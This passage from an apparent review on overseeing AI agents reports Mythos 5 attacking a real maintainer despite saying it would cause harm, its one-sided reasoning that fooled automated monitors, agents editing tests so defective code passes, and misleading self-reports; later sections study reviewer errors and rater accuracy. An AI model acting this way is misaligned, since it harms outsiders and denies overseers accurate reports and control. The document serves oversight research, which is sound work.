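1. They let the model carry on with the task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet.
2. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

If Mythos 5 had attacked *because* it thought the maintainer was simulated, its answers about an attack and its behavior should have changed together. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run.

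This is strong evidence against simple confusion. The model's stated belief changed but its behaviour didn't, so the belief probably didn't cause the attack. The model wasn't necessarily lying when it called the maintainer simulated, though. By Francis Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, it had revealed no belief about whether the maintainer was real. It may also have lacked a settled view and produced one when someone asked.

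The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and attacks fell from every run to 3 of 25 (12%, with a margin of roughly 3% to 31%). They rightly call the remaining attacks concerning, but the drop is also evidence about intent, because an agent that wanted to harm the maintainer would have had little reason to stop. Mythos 5 mostly obeyed the order not to attack, though it had mostly ignored evidence that attacking would hurt someone. That fits an agent that is intent on finishing its task, careless about other people and fairly obedient, which is different from both malice and confusion.

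Järviniemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, which they call "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which plenty of human programmers use. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and every invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let it continue.

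The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, and people are worse at spotting bad arguments for conclusions they know to be true. An agent could also lean towards "simulated" without any motive, because nearly everything in a hacking exercise is usually simulated. The attacks continued when the stated belief changed, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone judging which arguments are bad.

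Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

There are other reasons for caution. The edited summaries contradicted themselves in places, and Mythos 5 noticed. The reruns were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers also relied heavily on the models' reasoning traces and answers, which they acknowledge they had no clear way to verify.

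### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic had already made the opposite mistake with its own incidents, which were separate from the one at AISI but similar. Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave it to them, and they broke into real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. In September it withdrew that account and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

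Its reruns suggested different explanations for incidents that had looked much alike:

| Model | What it said about its target | What happened in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulation | Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour. Only unambiguous evidence stopped it. |
| An internal research model | It was part of a replica of the whole internet, until the model realised it wasn't and stopped | In most reruns it continued the attack |
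| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company that the exercise included | Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed |

Opus 4.7's behavior comes closest to honest confusion, although it almost never checked whether it had permission. The research model's decision to stop looked admirable in the original log, but the reruns suggest it was partly luck, so a rater who saw only that log would have judged the model too kindly.

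Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 had read the evidence fairly. It showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding history, and the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. A simple mistake about whether the system was real does not easily explain this, although Anthropic describes the model's answers to such questions as inconsistent.

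In October, on the day AISI released its replay study, Anthropic published its own reading of the AISI transcripts, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic thought the underlying failures pointed to wider problems with the model's conduct in tests. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI had suspended judgement on these records in August and reached a harsher verdict after rerunning them. Mythos 5 also stood out in Anthropic's reruns, but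 AISI and Anthropic shared findings as they worked, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations.

The figures depend heavily on the set-up. Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 new scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider 60% of the time, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In September, Anthropic had recreated one of its own incidents and found harmful behaviour in about 80% of runs for Mythos 5 and about 30% for each of the two newer models. Both tests found a much higher rate for Mythos 5 than for the other two. But a rater could use either 1% or 30% as a prior for Opus 5, and would read the next suspicious log very differently depending on the choice.

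It is also unclear why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or a growing ability to recognise tests. In just 2% of runs of AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Anthropic models considered this far more often. The same problem arises with the cheating agent that recognises the added line as a check. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, a clean rerun is weak evidence that it would behave well when it doesn't suspect one.

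The reasons models gave for stopping can help raters a little in inferring intent. When Opus 5 didn't attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 mostly reasoned that it had run into practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The logs would show no attack in either case, but only Opus 5's reasons are reassuring.

### Two ways to be wrong

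A rater can mistake confusion for malice, as Summerfield and colleagues feared, or dismiss something worse as confusion, as Anthropic did in July. The second mistake may become more common as models get better at producing explanations. Anthropic ran automated monitors on the transcripts of its incidents to check the reasoning traces for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody could be hurt. Human readers of the same trace had accepted it too.

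Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation isn't real. This seems right for deciding what to investigate, but evaluators who used the same rule to draw conclusions would find the same fault in Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The reruns suggest that one needed clearer limits, while the other would have ignored a good deal of clarification.

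Raters often have to act before anyone has done the reruns. The developer with the edited test thinks there is a 23% chance that the agent cheated, which is much too low for an accusation. But it is high enough to justify treating the agent as a possible cheat if missing a cheat would be more than about 3.3 times (0.77 divided by 0.23) worse than wrongly suspecting an innocent agent. Some precautions don't require a verdict. For example, if the developer makes the test file read-only, the agent can't edit it for any of the three reasons.

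## How reviewers miss errors in an agent's work

Most users care more about whether they can use an agent's work than about its motives. They are most likely to miss *silent defects*, which are errors that cause no crash, failed test or other visible sign of trouble. The overcharge in the delivery function becomes a silent defect once the agent changes the test to match it, because the test then passes.

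To catch a silent defect, a reviewer has to:

1. notice a reason to look more closely
2. choose a check that could expose the error
3. produce the evidence, by running the check or reading the work
4. understand what the evidence means
5. fix the work or reject it

A reviewer who fails at any one of these steps accepts the defect, sometimes after a good deal of checking.

### Where 71 reviews went wrong

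In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch errors in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. Participants had to get each program through automated checks before submitting it. The silent defects passed these checks, while the visible failures didn't and came with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

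In one task, the program had to calculate what each gym member owed, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge of 20 and a refund of 20 would have seen a balance of 20 instead of 0. Neither rerunning the example that came with the task nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily have revealed the error.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data (39%). The published counts show what happened to the other 43:

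| Where the review failed | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the required checks | 6 |
| Extra checks that weren't aimed at the task's requirements | 23 |
| A relevant test, but of a different risk | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect that the participant didn't recognise | 5 |
| A defect that the participant recognised but didn't manage to fix | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the automated checks. Their mistakes were mostly in choosing what to check. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without telling it what to look for. An agent that has misread a requirement may well check its code against the same misreading.

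One participant did better on a task about merging duplicate labels such as "HIIT" and "hiit". This person noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and saw the program fail.

In nine of the 43 misses, the participant had evidence of the defect, but in five of those nine they didn't see what it meant. A balance of 20 looks ordinary to someone who hasn't first worked out that it should be 0.

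Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Confidence, time and feedback

Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects participants fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. In the hardest task, the program wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes, and only one of 12 participants fixed the defect. Average confidence in that task was 4.08, compared with 4.50 in the billing task, where nine of 12 fixed the defect.

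People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But they gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, but the first figure includes time spent fixing the defects, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Time alone clearly wasn't enough to resolve a defect, since participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the hardest task and 6.1 on the billing task.

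Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had really done. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%:

| Stage reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
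| Resolved it, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Participants didn't check more often in the second round, but they seem to have checked better. The clearest change was that, when they had evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15 in the first round. Relevant checks and evidence also increased, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

Practice may explain part of the improvement, and suspicion probably explains some of it. One participant said that failing a task in the first round suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers rarely get such feedback, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary reviewing. Even with the feedback, participants were nearly as confident in the second round as in the first.

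A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues think the extra care may fade quickly, but they call this evidence suggestive because the second figure comes from just six people.

Another reason for doubt is that the rate fell to 9%, although participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Chance or differences between the participants probably account for some of the drop.

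### Believing a web agent

Finding errors in web research differs from testing code because the reviewer often has to retrace a search. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people find these errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

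In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they visited four times in a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these results are weak evidence of how often such agents fail in general.

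Another task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order, then read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, although the browser on the same screen showed two. The agent had written that entry itself, so the log in this case was closer to a self-report than to an independent record.

Some participants noticed a reason to check the agent's work but chose not to. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. Another asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, got five of the six, and called that "probably good enough".

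Participants also found the record long and repetitive, which made it hard to return to after doing something else.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays:

- The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes.
- The *Citation* display explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
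- The *Specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family didn't need guest passes.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
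| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers appear to come from counts of 9, 12 and 15 out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, so the errors in the Specification display may have been easier to spot.

Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more useful than these scores. Half of the participants explained at least one wrong verdict by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. The aquarium task shows why this mistake is tempting. A sensible plan is to look up the prices of the passes and the day tickets, multiply the ticket price by four visits, and subtract. The agent can follow this plan and still guess the youth price, and a flowchart of the steps could look the same whether it guessed the price or looked it up.

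A reasonable plan is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because a capable agent would produce one almost as often when its answer is wrong. The plan appeals to readers for much the same reasons that a story built from trial evidence appeals to a juror. Participants also compared the agent's steps with what they would have done, which can reveal an unusual approach but not a mistake made while following a familiar one.

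The amount of evidence reassured other participants. One accepted a wrong answer because the display supported "all the criteria that I can think of". A reader who checks this way will miss any criterion they have forgotten. Some participants didn't open all the screenshots when there were several.

The Specification also caused problems by hiding the agent's process. Participants went back to the agent's full record eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation display. Some complained that they had lost the context with the Specification. They wanted an overview that led them to the details.

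### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

The final interface was meant to provide this by placing the Specification next to the full record and linking each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant something contradicted the requirement.

The researchers wrote these lists by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly said it had met a requirement, the requirement got a green tick. This was realistic, because an automatic version could easily make the same mistake.

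Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with one close to the original. Half of the answers were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

- When people correctly found an error, they took 230 seconds instead of 271 (*g* = −0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12).
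- Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (*g* = 0.18, from −0.52 to 0.94).
- When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6 (*g* = 0.85, from 0.01 to 1.88).

The published averages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts:

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
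| Confidence on accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence on accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help people catch any more errors. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. The change in confidence matters more. With the original display, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less sure of it when it was wrong, but with the new interface they were about equally sure whether it was right or wrong, so low confidence was no longer a sign of an error.

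The green ticks may partly explain the missed errors, as the researchers suggest. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did something similar when they reran the supplied example.

The effect on confidence needs to be replicated because it is based on only 11 missed errors with each display. The study may also have missed a real difference in accuracy, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which few people would do in everyday use.

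### Complacency and habitual approval

Dissanayake and colleagues trace concern about people who supervise machines to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the people left to supervise it lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research found that reliable automation leads people to monitor it less, which researchers call *complacency*.

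The programming experiment isn't a good test of complacency, because two-thirds of the agent's programs were defective and nobody had much reason to relax. People probably have more reason to relax in ordinary work. In the preliminary interviews for that experiment, one of the 12 AI users described checking a system closely at first, then leaving it to work on its own once it was doing a good job.

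*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes similar habits, based on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents. These developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. Afterwards they often skimmed its output and summaries, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. Relying on the plan has the same weakness as the Flowchart, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents do depart from their plans. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided that the code "looked legit", and shipped it.

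Another developer, however, insisted on understanding every line before approving it. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents were less capable and mostly handled small tasks.

Agents also ask for permission to run commands, read files or connect to outside services. These actions can do harm that never appears in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did this.

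Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The developers were reporting their own habits, so the true rates could be higher.

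Repeated approval requests seem to make reviewers less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 21% of 107 practitioners said they approved requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to go faster.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because the requests they approved may all have been fine. Testing for carelessness takes requests that people ought to refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study that included such requests. Participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they approved 371 of 745 requests (about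 half) for actions that overstepped the agent's authority. The rate ranged from 40% to 67% depending on how the permissions worked.

Some permission prompts don't contain enough information for users to know they should refuse. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that contained too little information. Reading the prompts more closely would have done little to help in those 31, because the prompts didn't include the evidence users needed.

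Users can approve more actions automatically without becoming complacent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupted it more often, although The Decoder describes that increase as small. Some of them may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead.

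### When a light check is enough

If 5% of an agent's results contain a silent defect, and five more minutes of checking per result would catch half of those defects, a reviewer would spend 200 extra minutes, on average, for each defect caught. That would be worthwhile for software that bills customers, but not for a prototype that nobody will keep.

People tend to check an agent's work more carefully when more is at stake. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers let agents work freely on prototypes but reviewed changes to established software much more strictly. They argue that such shortcuts are necessary adaptations, not laziness. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One participant in the programming experiment said the tasks had felt low-stakes and not worth more effort, so people may catch more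 silent defects when the result matters to them.

Reviewers don't always check more closely when the stakes are higher. Wu and colleagues' survey included 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving requests without close review more often than other developers did, and low stakes can't explain the difference.

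## What improves raters' judgements

Paying raters extra for accuracy, which might be expected to make them check more carefully, did not clearly improve their judgements in one study. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people whether sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate, and offered some of them double pay for getting at least 80% right. On the sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

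Most other remedies change what raters see or how they record it. Some raise sensitivity (d′), while others only shift response bias (c).

### Showing the evidence

Evidence from somewhere else gives raters something to check an answer and its explanation against.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered hard factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Each question came with an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers had an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published averages.

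| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept answers, while links mainly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Even with links, participants did little better than guessing. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one, which is why d′ starts below zero.

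Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, those who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open links. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but bad sources could make a wrong answer look better.

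People look at evidence far more often when it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims to fact-check, each with an AI system's verdict and two documents they could open with a click. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. Their d′ was about 1.0 whether they saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither.

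Every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. It suggests that explanations can discourage checking, since 83% of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given one. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

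Jain and colleagues isolated the effect of evidence better. Their AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Separate groups saw different parts of this output. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | d′ | c |
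|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 39% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 55% | about 0.95 | about −0.60 |

The first two groups never saw the AI's verdict, so for them "agreed" means only that they reached the same verdict. The 55% is calculated from the group's overall accuracy, and the d′ and c values from the percentages.

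The quotations helped people tell accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts mostly made them follow the AI, including when it was wrong. The evidence that the quotations helped is modest, because the improvement in overall accuracy (p = 0.023) was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations had no detectable effect. Showing the verdicts with the AI's confidence in that round made raters less accurate than having no help.

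### Linking claims to the log

For an agent's work, the closest equivalent is a link from each claim in the report to the log entry that supports it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment's log shows a smaller gain or none. With links, a reviewer can search for claims marked as unsupported or contradicted and go straight to the relevant result. *LEDGER* (2026) also arranges an agent's records around its claims. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to find the web pages behind an answer and highlight the relevant passages.

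A link's reliability depends on who or what created it. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes links recorded by the software that runs the agent, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent itself declares. If an agent writes "All tests pass (see entry 4)", the reference is part of its self-report, so a reviewer has to check it like any other claim.

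Links also don't show what a report leaves out. In the delivery-charge example, a display could correctly link "All tests pass" to the test run in entry 4. Nothing would link to entry 3, where the agent edited the test, because the report never mentions that edit. A reviewer therefore also needs a list of the log entries that no claim refers to. That list would be very long for most sessions, but limiting it to edits would make it manageable.

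Missing log entries are a harder problem. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that reviewers need a list, fixed in advance, of the records that should exist, so that they can see which are missing. When the evidence is insufficient, its system gives no verdict. The system reproduced a manual audit of 1,392 past records. This shows that software can apply such rules, but not that the rules help people judge better.

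Even good links may not improve judgement, since the linked display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't help reviewers catch more errors.

### Considering other explanations

Evidence may not help a rater who has already reached a conclusion. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposite findings. Participants rated the study they agreed with as the better one, even when asked to be fair and unbiased. It helped to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

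A reviewer reading an agent's log could list several explanations and rate how likely each log entry would be under each one before choosing between them. The passing test run in entry 4 would be equally likely whether the agent was cheating, had misread the task or thought the test was out of date. A reviewer who notices this will no longer count it as evidence of good intentions.

This is meant to reduce people's bias towards their first explanation, and the death-penalty experiment measured only that bias. It had no cases with a known answer, so it can't show whether people got better at telling good studies from bad ones. Brenner and colleagues found a similar benefit when people rated the side of a legal case they hadn't seen, but that experiment had no right verdicts either.

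Giving raters arguments for both sides may not have the same effect as having them think of alternatives. In Jain and colleagues' study, one group saw two complete AI arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. They were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help. They didn't follow the AI's wrong verdicts more often, but they were no more accurate when its verdict was right. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and they suspect that some people ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other display. Palod and colleagues tested shorter two-sided explanations, which left readers more cautious than one-sided ones did.

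### Hiding suggestive information

Raters can also form an opinion before they see the evidence if someone tells them what to expect. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues showed five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that each had declared a match years earlier, but led them to believe that the prints came from a famous mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called them a match.

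Dror and others later proposed *linear sequential unmasking*. An examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. Information that isn't needed for the comparison, such as a confession, stays hidden. The examiner can later make some changes to the initial analysis but has to record them.

Irrelevant information can lower a rater's sensitivity, as well as shift their bias, if it pushes them in different directions on different cases. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1. On half the cases, a colleague's remark makes the reviewer trusting (c = −1), and on the other half it makes the reviewer suspicious (c = +1). If the remarks are unrelated to which reports are honest, the reviewer will accept 62% of the honest reports and 38% of the dishonest ones. The reviewer's d′ across all the cases is then only 0.62, and hiding the remarks would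 restore it to 1.

When judging an agent's work, a reviewer could read the user's request and the log first, then the agent's report, and the agent's reasoning last. The request has to stay visible because reviewers can't judge an edit without knowing what the user asked for. The reasoning comes last because it can persuade reviewers to see the situation as the agent did. This happened when Anthropic's reviewers accepted that Claude had thought the internet was simulated.

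No experiment seems to have tested this order on agent logs. The nearest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, whose raters were in effect blind to the AI's verdict when they saw only the search results and quotations. *Cognitive forcing*, which Warren and colleagues describe, also hides the AI's answer until users commit to their own. Earlier experiments found that this can reduce acceptance of wrong advice.

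AI systems that read logs may need similar protection. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that an automated auditor's findings can depend on the context it receives. One of its tools gives the auditor a count of the runs that contained a behaviour before the auditor reads any of them. This count could be a useful base rate, but it could also lead the auditor to see the behaviour in ambiguous cases.

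### Rubrics and training

Two raters can see the same action in a log and disagree because they apply different criteria. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person reviewed 30 records blind to check AI judges and disagreed with them on three. In all three, the agent was only supposed to answer a question but had edited a file, changing only comments or documentation. Under the rubric, any edit counted, but the reviewer had assumed that the edit had to matter.

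The person did misread the rubric, as the paper concludes, but their rule may be closer to what users care about. A clear rubric reveals such differences, so the researchers can decide which behaviour they want to measure. The reviewer could also answer "can't tell", and did so for two records that didn't contain enough evidence.

A rubric for agent logs should have reviewers record what happened before they interpret it. "Entry 3 changes the expected value from 10 to 12" is an observation that anyone with the log can check. "The agent hid the fault" is an inference about the agent's aim, so reviewers should record it separately, along with the observations that support it. This applies Summerfield and colleagues' advice about mentalistic wording to everyday reviews.

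Most of the evidence for rubrics shows that they help raters agree more with each other. There is also some evidence that structured methods make people more accurate when judging other people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can detect lies about 70% of the time when they use interview techniques designed for the purpose or tools such as checklists of the details that true accounts tend to contain. But a model can easily invent sights, sounds and times, so those checklists may not work on its reports.

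Practice may help too. In Jain and colleagues' first round, unassisted raters judged 75.1% of sentences correctly, and in a later round raters from the same pool judged 82.7% correctly. The researchers attribute the increase to practice, but the less accurate raters may have dropped out. Feedback about missed errors seemed to help Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, and it is probably more useful than practice alone.

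### Why pooling raters has a limit

Averaging several people's judgements cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that everyone makes for the same reason. For example, if ten people read only the message "Fixed. All tests pass.", all ten may wrongly accept it, and adding more raters won't help.

A formula shows how quickly this limits the benefit. Suppose *n* equally skilled raters score each report and we average their scores. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same ones. The sensitivity of the average is:

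d′ₙ = d′ × √(n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

As *n* grows, this approaches d′/√ρ and stops there. For raters with the same d′ as Ana (0.59), the results are:

| Number of raters | d′ if ρ = 0 | d′ if ρ = 0.25 | d′ if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.18 | 0.83 |

Raters seem to share many errors. In Jain and colleagues' first round, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters each had an independent 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority probably did worse because some sentences misled most raters.

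Majority voting can also strengthen a bias. Suppose Ana accepts 80% of honest reports and 60% of dishonest ones. The majority of five independent raters like her would accept 94% of the honest reports and 68% of the dishonest ones. They would be better than Ana at telling the two apart (d′ would rise from 0.59 to 1.10), but they would miss more dishonest reports because their bias toward accepting would be stronger (c would fall from −0.55 to −1.02). If two objections were enough to flag a report, the same five raters would catch 66% of the dishonest reports, compared with Ana's 40%, but would wrongly flag 26% of the honest ones, compared with her 20%.

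Giving raters different evidence therefore makes more sense than adding more raters who see the same report. One could read the log while another runs the program. Both should write down a verdict before they discuss the case, because one rater's mistake could otherwise influence the other's verdict.

### When an AI system says someone is lying

An accurate AI judge could help more than another person would, but only if people use its verdicts well. Loconte and colleagues tested this by showing 373 participants accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. Half of the accounts contained lies. Participants also saw verdicts that they were told came from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up these verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. The accounts came from people, so the results may not apply to statements by AI systems.

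The fake detector rated each account on a 100-point scale from certainly a lie to certainly true, and participants then did the same. Participants moved an average of 19 points towards belief when the detector rated an account as a lie, but only 5 points towards disbelief when it rated an account as true.

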